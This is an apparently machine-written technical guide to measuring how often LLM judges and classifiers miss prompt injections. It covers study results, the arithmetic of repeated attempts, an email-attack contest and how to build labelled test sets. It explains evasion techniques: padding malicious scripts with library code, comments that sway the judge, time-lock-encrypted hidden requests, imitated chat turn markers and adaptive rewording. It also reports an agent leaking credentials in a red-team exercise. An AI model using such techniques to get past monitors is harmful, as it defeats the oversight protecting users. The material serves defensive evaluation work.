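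In the Cloudflare study, the size of a script affected detection more than any comment did. The models detected nearly all the malicious scripts smaller than 500 kilobytes, but only 12% to 18% of those larger than three megabytes. The large files consisted mostly of legitimate library code, with a few malicious lines. Cloudflare attributes the misses to the harmless code diluting the model's attention.

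A simpler explanation for part of the drop is that some scripts were too long for the models. The models could accept between 376 kilobytes and 2.8 megabytes of code, so none could take in a whole script over three megabytes. Cloudflare shortened 47 of the 100 scripts to fit, which may have removed some of the malicious lines. Cloudflare says models also missed malicious code that did fit, but the 12% to 18% figure combines the two cases. The study included no harmless scripts, so the false alarm rate is unknown, even for the small files where detection was near-perfect.

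Cloudflare found that average detection fell from 67.3% to 53.3% when the misleading comments made up less than 1% of a file. It suggests that a few comments can influence a model without arousing suspicion. But comments usually make up such a small share only in large files, and the models already did badly on those, so file size may also explain some of the drop.

A developer can reduce dilution by splitting a long document into pieces, as Prompt Guard's documentation recommends, and blocking the document if any piece looks suspicious. But each additional piece is another chance for a false alarm. If a judge flags 1% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of harmless 20-piece documents (1 − 0.99²⁰). Splitting can also separate an instruction from the text that makes its purpose clear.

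A judge can miss injections in short inputs too. The longest injected document in Biswas's test had 206 tokens, less than a page, but the judge missed most of the injections that changed the form of the output.

### The judge may fail to give a verdict

Some attacks get past a judge by keeping it from giving a usable verdict. When Cloudflare added a thousand or more comments to a script, two of the frontier models sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a version of the Llama judge that had to reason step by step ran out of space before giving a usable answer on the adversarial inputs.

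Safety training can have a similar effect. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the models that Chen and colleagues tested as judges, refused to classify between 25% and 30% of the pages, depending on the format. An application that treats a missing verdict as approval will let through every attack among those pages. One that blocks them will also block harmless pages. On HTML pages, Fable's false-positive rate rose from 6.5% among the pages it classified to 23.6% when every refusal counted as a flag.

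### How often frontier models miss attacks

Many of the results so far come from judges with seven or eight billion parameters. Chen and colleagues gave newer and larger models the same task, using a published detection prompt. The test contained 9,175 pages with an injection and a clean copy of each. The approximate miss rates below can be calculated from the accuracy and false-positive rates they report for HTML, because the two groups are the same size.

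| Judge | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 1.4% |

The gap between Llama and the other models shows that an old, small judge can be a poor guide to current ones. But the newer models still trade misses against false alarms. The four that missed the fewest attacks each flagged at least one in seven clean pages, while Opus 5.5 raised fewer false alarms but missed about one in five attacks.

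These miss rates are probably too low, because language models helped choose the attacks. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each vote twice on every candidate page, and kept a page only if at least four of the six votes were for injection. The test therefore excludes any attack that all three models failed to recognise. This selection particularly favours GPT-5.5, which was one of the voters.

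GPT-5.5 missed many more attacks in *From Detection to Decision*, where it let through 17.1% of 41,981 attacks and flagged 13.0% of harmless inputs. Most of those attacks came from BIPIA, which includes many requests for ordinary tasks, much like the pancake request. The two studies also used different prompts, so the attacks may not explain the whole difference. Whatever the cause, a frontier model's miss rate can vary several-fold between tests.

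### What a theorem about filters rules out

Better models and prompts may reduce misses further, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models, no fast filter can block every prompt that leads to harmful output. Their result covers harmful prompts in general, not just injections.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to create but slow to solve. The attacker multiplies two large prime numbers to get *n*, picks a random number *r*, and uses this as the puzzle:

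*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

To solve it, one starts with *r*, squares it *t* times, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by *n*. Someone who knows the two primes can take a shortcut, but everyone else is assumed to need roughly *t* steps, one after another.

The attacker uses the puzzle's solution as a key to encrypt a harmful request. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. A language model makes random choices as it generates text, so the attacker can generate an innocent-looking prompt by using these bits in place of the random choices. A filter that can't run for *t* steps can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one by the same generator. The target model in the proof recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

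The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are as slow to solve as cryptographers think, that the filter runs much faster than the target model, and that innocent prompts vary enough to have room for the hidden bits. Most importantly, Ball and colleagues design the target model to find and decrypt hidden requests. An ordinary email assistant doesn't do this, so the attack would not affect it.

Ball and colleagues concede that their model may seem contrived, but argue that weaknesses that once looked artificial have later caused real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million in a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform. They also prove that much slower filters can be defeated, but those proofs assume that the target model cooperates with the attacker, for instance by sharing a secret key.

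That history is a good reason not to promise that a filter will stop everything, but it reveals little about how often a judge misses attacks in ordinary traffic. The theorem shows that a bad case exists, not how likely one is, so a judge could catch 99% of the injections in a company's email without contradicting the theorem.

The main theorem also doesn't apply to a judge that is as slow and capable as its target. Ball and colleagues argue that such a filter would be pointless, since one could use it in place of the untrusted model. That makes sense when people distrust the model, but with prompt injection, the developer may trust the model and distrust the email it reads. A second call to the same model can still be useful, because this time the model is instructed to check the email for an injection instead of summarizing it.

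### Whether a model should guard a model

Lakera, a security company, rejects using an LLM judge as a security boundary. It argues that a judge is open to the same kind of manipulation as the model it protects, so an attacker can target both. In its words, "If your defense can be prompt injected, it's not a defense." Lakera recommends purpose-built classifiers that don't follow instructions, with LLMs adding further checks. It sells such a classifier, and it offers no measurements of its own to support the argument.

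Biswas's test with the added instruction supports part of Lakera's case. The instruction made the judge worse but did not cause either encoder to miss any attack it had previously caught. Encoders can still be evaded, however. An attacker facing one would leave out the instruction and change the wording in other ways, and Biswas found that automatic rewording got most attacks past both encoders.

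When the input contained no text aimed at the judge, Biswas's judge was the strongest detector overall. It missed 31.2% of direct injections, while the three encoders missed 53% to 84%. On injections that changed the form of the output, the judge ranked a random injected document above a random harmless one about 91% of the time. The encoders did so only 42% to 63% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

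Judges also caught more attacks than released encoders in other comparisons. In *From Detection to Decision*, both versions of Prompt Guard missed more than 90% of attacks, while GPT-5.5 missed 17.1% with a similar false-positive rate. Le and colleagues also found a large difference on messages to public-service chatbots.

Lakera's position is better supported when a classifier has trained on the kind of text it will screen. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, the Horizon-Labs encoder caught 82% and 100% of injections on the two agent benchmarks, more than either small judge. Chen and colleagues trained a detector with only 0.8 billion parameters on 29,500 pairs of web pages. On the HTML test pages, it missed about 2% of injections and flagged 1.4% of clean pages, a combination that none of the frontier judges matched. But the training and test pages came from the same collection, so this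 detector might do much worse on pages from other sources.

A model can recognise an injected instruction as a judge even when it would obey that instruction as an agent, so Lakera's claim that a judge shares its target's weaknesses is only partly right. Chen and colleagues tested 15 models in both roles. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection as an agent, the same model flagged the page when asked to look for one. This figure somewhat overstates the models' ability to detect injections, since some flagged pages indiscriminately. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, flagged 67% of the clean HTML pages. In the other 26% of cases, the model followed the injection as an agent and missed it as a judge, which is the failure Lakera warns about.

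Lakera also warns that when judges fail, nothing in the logs shows it. This is true, but it applies to encoders as well. In *From Detection to Decision*, the larger Prompt Guard gave the attacks it missed an average attack probability of about 1%, so its scores gave no sign that it had missed anything.

A developer who can afford both has a reason to run an encoder alongside the judge, because the added instruction in Biswas's test made the judge miss attacks but helped the encoder catch them.

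## Recall when the attacker can try again

Researchers usually measure recall on a fixed set of attacks and give each attack one chance to get past the judge. A real attacker can send an email, see whether it worked and then send a different one. If a stranger sends the assistant a hundred versions of the pancake request, the judge has to catch all of them. Recall therefore depends on who writes the attacks and how often they can try, as well as on the judge.

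### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a judge has a miss rate of *m*, and every attempt has that same chance of getting through, whatever happened to the others. The judge catches one attempt with probability 1 − *m* and all of *k* attempts with probability (1 − *m*)^*k*. The chance that at least one attempt gets through is therefore:

1 − (1 − *m*)^*k*

| Miss rate | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
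|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 64% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

Against a judge with 95% recall, an attacker has a better than even chance of getting at least one injection past it in 14 attempts. If the developer cuts the miss rate from 5% to 1%, the attacker needs about five times as many attempts for the same chance. That improvement may not matter much to an attacker who can automate the attempts.

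An attack that gets past the judge also has to work on the assistant. If the assistant obeys a share *s* of the attacks the judge misses, each attempt succeeds with probability *m* × *s*. With a miss rate of 5% and an assistant that obeys one in five missed attacks, the probability is 1%, so the second row of the table applies.

The formula holds only if failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker, but each flagged email also alerts the developer. If the application blocks a sender after three flagged emails, an attacker facing a 5% miss rate has a 14% chance of getting anything through (1 − 0.95³), however many emails they planned to send. Blocking works only if the application can tell that the emails come from the same person. An attacker might use new addresses, or practise on a copy of the judge that nobody is monitoring.

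### Why attempts are not independent

An attacker's attempts tend to resemble one another, so when one fails, the others often fail too. In the extreme case, if a judge always gives the same verdict on the same email, sending that email again doesn't improve the attacker's chances. A judge may also catch one kind of attack easily and miss another, and an attacker who keeps trying the first kind will keep failing.

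Suppose one attacker in ten has found a style that the judge misses 41% of the time, and the judge misses only 1% of the other attackers' attempts. The average miss rate is still 5%. A randomly chosen attacker has a 26% chance of getting through within 20 attempts and a 67% chance within 100. If the judge missed 5% of every attacker's attempts, those chances would be 64% and 99.4%. For a given average miss rate, variation between attackers always lowers the chance that repeated attempts succeed.

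An attacker who sees which emails fail can change the next one, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. If the miss rate starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point with each attempt, the chance that at least one email gets through in 20 attempts is 96%.

Attackers can also reuse an attack that works. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. When Anthropic ran that prompt 25 times, Claude sent out the employee's credentials 24 times. The instructions came from the user, so a classifier had nothing unusual to catch. An individual prompt can therefore work almost every time even when the average success rate is low.

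Tests of models' own resistance to injection give some idea of how these effects combine. Anthropic reports that attackers on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time in one attempt and 5% to 6% of the time within 100 adaptive attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for an older model, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives figures for two newer ones. The last column of the table below applies the formula to the single-attempt success rate.

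| Target model | Success on one attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 100 | 5–6% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

These rates measure how often an attacker redirects the model rather than how often a judge misses an attack, but the same arithmetic applies to both. In every row, repeated attempts helped the attacker less than the formula predicts. The comparison is weakest for Opus 4.7, because a true single-attempt rate of 0.06% would round to 0.1% and predict about 6% after 100 attempts. The gap for Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts is far too large for rounding to explain. A likely reason is that the scenarios differ in difficulty, so attackers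 succeed quickly in the easy ones and spend most of their remaining attempts on the hard ones.

Against Opus 5, the success rate was still ten times higher within 15 attempts than on one, and against Opus 4.7 it rose at least fiftyfold over 100 attempts. The formula also doesn't give an upper limit. If a developer measures the miss rate on attacks that weren't written to fool the judge, an attacker who studies the judge may succeed much more often than the formula predicts.

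### An email contest with 461,640 attempts

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public contest in which 839 participants could keep attacking an LLM judge and several other defences. They tried to take control of a simulated email assistant. A participant wrote an email, and a simulated user then asked the assistant to summarise recent messages or answer a question about them. The attack succeeded if the assistant read the email, the defence failed to flag it, and the assistant sent a specified message to a specified address.

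There were four settings. In the first two, the assistant always read the attacker's email, along with one other message in the first setting and nine others in the second. In the third, the assistant searched for messages on a topic, so the attacker's email also had to appear in the search results. The fourth also used search, but the attacker had to get the assistant to send them a profit forecast from another message. The target models were Phi-3-medium, an open model, and GPT-4o-mini.

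Participants faced three kinds of detector:

- an LLM judge, which the organisers prompted to flag injections;
- Prompt Shield, a text classifier from Microsoft;
- TaskTracker, which compares a language model's activations before and after it reads the emails, and looks for signs that the model's task has changed.

Other versions of the task used spotlighting (the marking method described earlier) or combined all the defences. The organisers set the detectors to flag fewer than 5% of harmless emails in their test data.

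The first phase ran for eight weeks from December 2024 and drew 370,724 submissions. A second phase ran for five weeks in March and April 2025 and drew another 90,916. For the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences with a newer version of the classifier, newer models for TaskTracker and a revised prompt for the judge. They also blocked close paraphrases of earlier attacks.

After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the detectors on every distinct email that had caused the assistant to call its email tool (25,323 from the first phase and 3,688 from the second). The recall figures below come from that replay. Ranges cover different versions of the same detector. The last two columns come from the first phase of the contest.

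| Detector | Recall, first-phase attacks | Recall, second-phase attacks | Teams that succeeded in the fourth setting | Average submissions before a team's first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 99.4% | 96.5% | 31.8% | 506 |
| TaskTracker | 76.1–94.9% | 89.6–99.8% | 44.0% | 159 |
| Text classifier | 60.4–67.8% | 42.5–48.7% | 60.0% | 89 |

The team success rates are for GPT-4o-mini and count only teams that tried that version of the task. The judge caught 99.4% of the first-phase attacks, yet almost a third of the teams that faced it eventually got past it and made the assistant send the forecast. Both can be true because a team needed only one successful email, while recall is averaged over all emails. Many of the replayed emails also came from teams trying to beat a different defence, so 99.4% does not measure the judge's recall against people targeting it.

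Teams that beat the judge needed an average of 506 submissions, almost six times as many as teams that beat the classifier. These averages exclude teams that gave up. The standard deviation for the judge was 948 submissions, nearly twice the average, so some teams must have needed far more than 506. Teams could also reuse an attack from one version of the task on another, which makes the count for the second version look low.

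The judge missed 0.6% of the replayed attacks from the first phase and 3.5% of those from the second, while every version of TaskTracker improved. The judge was the best detector on the first-phase attacks, but two versions of TaskTracker had higher recall on the second-phase ones. Which detector looks best can therefore depend on when the attacks were collected.

The judge's advantage over the classifier may come partly from the judge flagging emails more readily. When Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the contest's detectors on 1,000 real workplace emails from Enron, the judge flagged 5.0% and the classifier flagged none. A lower threshold would presumably have raised the classifier's recall, but it is hard to say by how much.

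Combining all the defences worked best. In the fourth setting, 16.6% of teams beat the combination, about half the rate for the judge alone. In the second phase, nobody beat it when it protected GPT-4o-mini, but the organisers had changed several things at once, so this result can't be attributed to any one change. The combination also flagged 10% of the Enron emails, which Abdelnabi and colleagues consider too many for ordinary use without further adjustment.

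### Evading a detector can weaken the attack

Rewording an email to get it past a judge may also make the assistant less likely to obey it. The first phase of the contest provides some evidence for this. The table shows the emails that the assistant read, divided by whether a detector flagged them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the assistant read | 183,000 | 180,000 |
| Assistant called the email tool | 34,000 (19%) | 7,200 (4%) |
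| Assistant sent the right message to the right address | 21,400 (12%) | 3,000 (2%) |

The contest let the assistant process flagged emails too, so the organisers know what those emails would have done if they had gone undetected. About 41,000 emails triggered the tool, and only 7,200 of them also escaped detection. Fewer than 1% of all submissions met every condition for success.

Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret the difference between 19% and 4% as a tradeoff between evading detection and achieving the attacker's goal. That is plausible, since a clear command is easier for both the judge and the assistant to recognise, but the figures probably exaggerate the effect. The versions of the task that used only spotlighting had no detector, so every email sent to them counts as not flagged, and spotlighting made the assistant less likely to call the tool. Some participants also sent emails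 that were not attacks, to see how the defences responded. A good detector would let those emails through, and they would not trigger the tool.

Biswas's smaller experiment, described in the previous section, found no clear difference in strength between the attacks that encoders missed and the ones they caught. Developers therefore can't safely assume that the attacks a judge misses are weak. They can measure *s* directly by running the missed attacks on the target model, instead of using the success rate of all attacks.

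Attackers can also reuse what they learn on one system against another. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed emails from the contest on models that had not been part of it, without adjusting the emails for those models. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o and 22.8% against GPT-5. Limiting the number of attempts against one company's assistant therefore protects it less than it seems to, because an attacker may start with emails that have already worked elsewhere.

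### Defences that failed, and two that held up better

Some published defences fail much more often against adaptive attackers than their original tests suggested. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most of them found attack success rates near zero. Three of the four stand-alone detectors in that study were encoder classifiers and the fourth was a proprietary Google product, so the study is only indirect evidence about LLM judges. Known-answer detection does use an LLM, and in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) reduced its detection rate to as low as 1.5%.

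AgentWatcher, the judge that reads only the passages most likely to have influenced an action, did better in its developers' own tests. Wang and colleagues tried six adaptive attacks on a code-completion dataset. Four added a fixed piece of text meant to sway the judge, and the other two used programs that revised the attack using feedback from both the judge and the target model. Wang and colleagues describe the attacks' success rates as relatively low. They think this is because the markers around the untrusted text helped the judge tell its own instructions from the attacker's.

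This test was harder than replaying old attacks because the two programs could learn from the judge's answers. But it covered only one dataset and no human attackers, and both programs were adapted from general methods for attacking language models. Nasr and colleagues argue that general methods with small budgets are too weak to show that a defence is robust. Wang and colleagues say that it is still very difficult to build a defence that withstands strong adaptive attacks.

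The evidence for DataFilter, which deletes injections from a text, is weaker on this point. In the DataFilter paper, Wang and colleagues tested it on attacks whose wording was not in its training data. In one agent benchmark with GPT-4o as the target model, DataFilter cut the success rate of a basic attack from 34.4% to 2.0% and that of a more forceful version from 38.6% to 0.0%. The team also wrote attacks that referred to the user's task to make the injections seem relevant.

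Those results show that DataFilter can handle unfamiliar wording. But an attacker who knows the user's task is not necessarily adaptive, and the attacks in these tests followed set patterns that did not change when DataFilter removed them. The team left out attacks optimised by a program, which are harder to mount against the closed models that DataFilter mainly aims to protect. This omission was reasonable for a first evaluation, but an attacker who can observe DataFilter's effects and try again might do better.

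### What to report about an adaptive test

A success rate from an adaptive test means little unless readers know how many attempts the attacker had and what the rate counts. Anthropic tested Claude as a browser agent against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. With improved safeguards, 1.4% of the attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, compared with 8.0% for the model alone. The 1.4% is a share of attacks, not of environments. If each attempt independently had a 1.4% chance of success, the attacker would succeed at least once in 76% of environments. If nearly all the successes came from a few vulnerable environments, that share would be much lower. Researchers should therefore report both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of attackers or environments with at least one success.

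Feedback determines how quickly an attacker can learn. Participants in the email contest found out after each submission whether the assistant had read the email, whether the defence had flagged it, and whether the assistant had called the tool correctly. A stranger attacking a company's assistant would usually learn less. They might notice that a forwarded message arrived, but if nothing arrived, they would not know whether the judge had blocked the email or the assistant had ignored it. Nasr and colleagues distinguish between attackers who see only a system's final output, those who also see its scores, and those who have full access to the model. A judge could do well against the first group and badly against the other two.

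Researchers should also say what the attacker knew about the defence. The contest's organisers explained how each defence worked but kept secret the assistant's instructions, the exact spotlighting markers and the name of the email tool. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human attackers the details of any defence in the system, which is a sensible default because a judge that depends on a secret prompt becomes weaker if the prompt leaks. A second test in which attackers don't get those details could show how much secrecy helps.

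Finally, the budget includes people, time and computing power. The contest offered prize money, lasted 13 weeks and imposed no penalty for failure, so its participants may have been more persistent than many real attackers. Nasr and colleagues go further and give the attacker a large amount of computing power to find out whether a defence can be broken at all. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors could beat it in a day. A company deciding whether to use a judge may also want to know how much an attack costs, since an expensive one will deter some people. The kind of attacker also matters. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, an automated search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

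## Building a labelled set of attacks and harmless text

To measure recall, a developer needs a calibration set, a labelled collection of attacks and harmless texts used to set the judge's threshold and measure its accuracy. Two teams can test the same judge on the same emails and report different recall because they disagree about which emails are attacks. The developer should therefore write down a labelling rule before collecting any texts.

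### Deciding what counts as an attack

There are at least three plausible rules:

- Under a presence rule, an email is an attack if it contains any instruction.
- Under a conflict rule, it is an attack if it contains an instruction that would redirect the assistant from the user's task.
- Under an outcome rule, it is an attack if the assistant follows such an instruction.

The supplier's email, with its request for a pancake recipe, gets different labels depending on the rule, the user's task and what the assistant does:

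| User's task and assistant's response | Presence rule | Conflict rule | Outcome rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the email; the assistant adds a recipe | Attack | Attack | Attack |
| Summarise the email; the assistant ignores the request | Attack | Attack | Harmless |
| Send the supplier whatever they ask for; the assistant sends a recipe | Attack | Harmless | Harmless |

The presence rule is the easiest to apply, but it would label much of an ordinary inbox as attacks, because people use email to ask each other for things. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that most existing detectors effectively use this rule and raise false alarms as a result. In its example, a writing assistant calls a grammar checker, which might return "use active voice for clarity", an instruction that helps with the user's task.

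Jia and colleagues instead compare each text with the instruction that has priority over it, which for a tool's output is the user's request. They label the text as containing a conflicting instruction, a compatible instruction or no instruction. A classifier trained on these three labels caught conflicting instructions better than one trained on only two. Recording compatible instructions separately is therefore worthwhile, even if the judge only answers yes or no.

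An advantage of the outcome rule is that software can often apply it. In the email contest from the previous section, no simulated user asked the assistant to send anything, so any email that triggered the sending tool was a working attack. About 29,000 of the 208,095 distinct submissions triggered it, according to Abdelnabi and colleagues.

However, outcome labels are valid only for the target model that was tested. In the test by Biswas described earlier, Qwen2.5-7B obeyed 41% of the injections. The outcome rule would label the other 59% harmless and count any flags on them as false alarms. A developer who later switched the assistant to another model would have to label everything again.

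The conflict rule suits a judge that reads an email before the assistant does, because there is no outcome yet. The developer can still record the outcome later in a separate column and use it to work out how many missed attacks would have succeeded. For a judge that checks proposed actions, the label should describe the action instead of the email.

To apply the conflict rule, annotators need to see the user's task next to each email. They can also ask three questions that Abdelnabi and colleagues propose for future detectors: whether the instruction addresses the user or the assistant, which actions fit the task, and whether the user asked for the action.

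Some cases will remain unclear. If the user says "deal with this email" and the supplier asks for a copy of last month's invoices, sending them could help the user or leak information. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that an attacker can always construct a context in which a forbidden transfer of information looks legitimate, and that stricter rules will block legitimate transfers. If they are right, no labelling rule can settle every case from the text alone. Annotators need an "unclear" label and a list of decided examples that they add to as they work.

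### Matching the unit to what the judge reads

The unit of detection is the piece of text that receives one label and one verdict. It should be exactly what the deployed judge receives. If the application splits long emails into pieces, each piece needs its own label, and only the pieces that contain the injected instruction should be labelled as attacks.

The format of harmless text can matter as much as its content. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ProtectAI's encoder flagged 1.2% of ordinary business emails, but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs on one agent benchmark and 66.9% on another. PIGuard gave its highest possible injection score to a tool's message that a password had been updated. A false-positive rate measured on plain emails may therefore greatly understate the rate for an assistant that receives emails wrapped in a tool's data format.

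The same study labelled tool outputs by comparing runs with and without an attack. Agent benchmarks include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Running those calls with no attacker and no language model produced 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks, all harmless by construction. The study then placed an attack in the simulated environment, repeated the calls, and labelled any output that differed from its clean version as injected. Searching the outputs for the attack text would have been less reliable, because AgentDojo's formatting splits long text across lines. A developer could do the same with a test mailbox by fetching each email with and without an added instruction.

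It also helps to record which task each output belongs to. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs, but 59.8% of the tasks had at least one flagged output. The share of tasks affected matters more to users, because a single false alarm can make a task fail.

### Three errors in one benchmark

Biswas describes three errors made while building the benchmark of injected documents used in earlier sections.

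The first version of the set contained the injected instructions without any documents around them, so the detectors had no document in which to find an injection. This could explain why they rated the instructions they missed as almost certainly harmless, a result that had looked important. Biswas therefore changed each item to an instruction inside a document.

Biswas then trained a detector on standalone prompts and tested it on documents. It flagged nearly every document, including the harmless ones, because it had learned to recognise the kind of text it was trained on rather than injections. The detector would have looked excellent if judged by recall alone. Biswas replaced it with released detectors.

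The third error was to count every BIPIA instruction as an attack. The detectors gave the injected documents about the same average score as the harmless ones. Biswas looked at the instructions and found that many were ordinary requests, such as recommending a book, which a detector could reasonably let through. Biswas kept only scams, misinformation and five categories that change the form of the output, such as replacing words with emoji.

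Whether that last correction is right depends on the labelling rule. Under the conflict rule, a request for a book recommendation, like one for a pancake recipe, is an attack if the user only wanted a summary. Biswas's detectors never saw the user's task and so could not apply this rule, which made it reasonable to leave these requests out. A developer whose judge does see the task should keep them and report them separately. Biswas's own line between harmless requests and attacks is also unclear, because the paper gives translating a response as an example of a harmless request but keeps BIPIA's translation category among the attacks.

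The text in the corrected benchmark still doesn't resemble email. Half of the inputs in the indirect test had 19 tokens or fewer, and the instruction always came at the end.

### Choosing sources

Public datasets are a quick way to start, but each contains too much of something.

BIPIA combines emails, tables and code with a separate list of attack instructions, so a short list can produce thousands of examples. These instructions usually have nothing to do with the document, whereas a real attacker might write a request that fits the conversation. BIPIA is also a poor source of harmless text. In the version assembled for *When Benchmarks Lie*, 95% of the 15,000 examples were attacks. Because BIPIA is public, detectors may have trained on it. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs.

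LLMail-Inject, the dataset from the email contest, contains attacks that people wrote and revised against real defences. Almost all of them are meant to make an assistant send an email. The top teams relied heavily on imitating the special markers that separate turns in a chat, a trick that may not work on other systems. Some submissions were not attacks, so the 29,000 that triggered the tool are a safer choice than the full collection. About 3,000 of those also escaped detection, which makes them a good stress test but means that recall on them will be lower than on attacks in general.

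The prompt-injections dataset from the software company deepset has 662 short messages, of which 263 are attacks. The attacks are direct injections with no document around them, so they are useful for testing how well a judge screens what users type, but not how well it screens emails.

Red-team finds are attacks written by people the developer asks to break the system, or by participants in a public competition. They tend to over-represent whatever worked on the models available at the time, and one successful trick can dominate the collection if testers keep using it. To limit this, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) took at most nine successful attacks for each combination of model and target behaviour, which produced 2,679 attacks covering 41 behaviours. The researchers published only a subset of the attack texts, which makes it less likely that future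 detectors will be trained on the rest.

Incidents are the most realistic source, but there are few of them, and they include only attacks that were noticed. If the current judge flagged an attack, it will probably catch it again in the test. Attacks that the judge missed and nobody reported won't be in the set, so recall measured on incidents is likely to be higher than the judge's true recall.

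Synthetic examples can fill gaps with little effort, but they often repeat a few templates. *Beyond Pattern Matching* made 30 attacks by combining six types of document with five styles of instruction, such as commands in capital letters and requests for an administrator's password. A judge that recognised only those five styles would have perfect recall on these attacks.

Language models can write more varied attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on 12 families of techniques from the contest. Ninety worked against GPT-5.4-mini and ten against GPT-5.2. The rest may still be attacks under the conflict rule, but a synthetic attack won't necessarily do any damage.

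Combining sources creates another problem if the attacks come from some datasets and the harmless texts from others. Of the 17 datasets in the main results of *When Benchmarks Lie*, six contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text. A simple classifier identified a text's dataset 96.6% of the time. A detector trained on such a mixture could therefore do well by labelling anything that resembles an Enron email as harmless.

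A better method is to start with a pool of harmless emails and insert attacks into copies of some of them. The attacks and the harmless examples then have the same senders, topics and formatting.

### Adding harmless text that looks suspicious

A judge can have a low false-positive rate on routine emails and still block most harmless emails that contain the word "ignore". To check for this, a developer needs harmless examples that resemble attacks.

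Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a set of 339 such prompts called NotInject. They first looked for words that rank much higher by frequency in attacks than in ordinary prompts. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise then removed words that had little to do with injections. GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the remaining words, 113 of each kind, and people reviewed the results. Four open detectors each wrongly flagged more than 40% of the prompts as attacks.

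Newer detectors do better, but some still react to the number of suspicious words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guard model Granite flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. These percentages represent two and twelve prompts, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

NotInject's prompts are short and stand alone, which makes them an imperfect test for a judge that reads emails. *CAPTURE* (2025) adapted the idea by placing the same trigger words in harmless requests to specific applications. For an email assistant, the developer could collect:

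- a colleague's request to forward a report
- an automated notice that tells the recipient to disregard an earlier message
- a security newsletter that quotes an injection
- a note to the assistant that the user wrote

Emails that quote an injection, such as a newsletter describing an attack, are hard to label. The quoted text is identical to an attack, but the sender isn't asking anyone to follow it. The labelling guide should include a rule for such emails, especially since an assistant might obey the quotation anyway.

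Results for these hard cases should be reported separately from results for ordinary emails. Suppose a judge flags 1% of ordinary emails and 10% of hard ones. If the harmless half of the calibration set contains equal numbers of each, the false-positive rate is 5.5%. If only 2% of the harmless emails in a real inbox are hard cases, the false-positive rate in that inbox is about 1.2%.

### Grouping examples

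The same problem affects recall. Suppose a judge catches 95% of injections meant to trigger an unauthorised action and 20% of those meant to trigger an unrelated task. Its recall is 80% if four fifths of the attacks are of the first kind, but 35% if only one fifth are. The developer should divide the set into strata (groups that share a feature, such as the attacker's goal) and report recall for each.

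*From Detection to Decision* gives results for each dataset and for the whole mixture. It leaves out rates that can't be calculated for a dataset, such as the false-positive rate when there are no harmless examples.

### Near-duplicates and splits

A large set may contain few distinct attacks. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) tested a detector on 39,200 attack samples (7 × 7 × 100 × 8), but these used only eight attack methods. A detector that learns to recognise one method can therefore get 4,900 samples right.

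Software can remove exact copies, ignoring differences in spacing and capital letters, and group texts with similar wording. A person can then check the borderline cases. The inserted instructions and the surrounding documents need separate comparisons, because comparing whole texts would make two different attacks in the same long newsletter look like duplicates and would miss the same attack repeated in two different newsletters. Harmless text needs checking too. In the collection used for *When Benchmarks Lie*, 10.5% of examples were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless.

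The developer can keep variants of an attack, since small changes in wording can reveal a brittle judge. The developer then divides the set into two parts, one for writing the judge's prompt and setting its threshold, and a held-out set used only for the final measurement. All variants of an attack must go in the same part. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) puts near-copies into "lineage groups" and holds out whole groups. It warns that treating the copies as independent leaks information between the parts and makes results look more precise than they are (see the next section).

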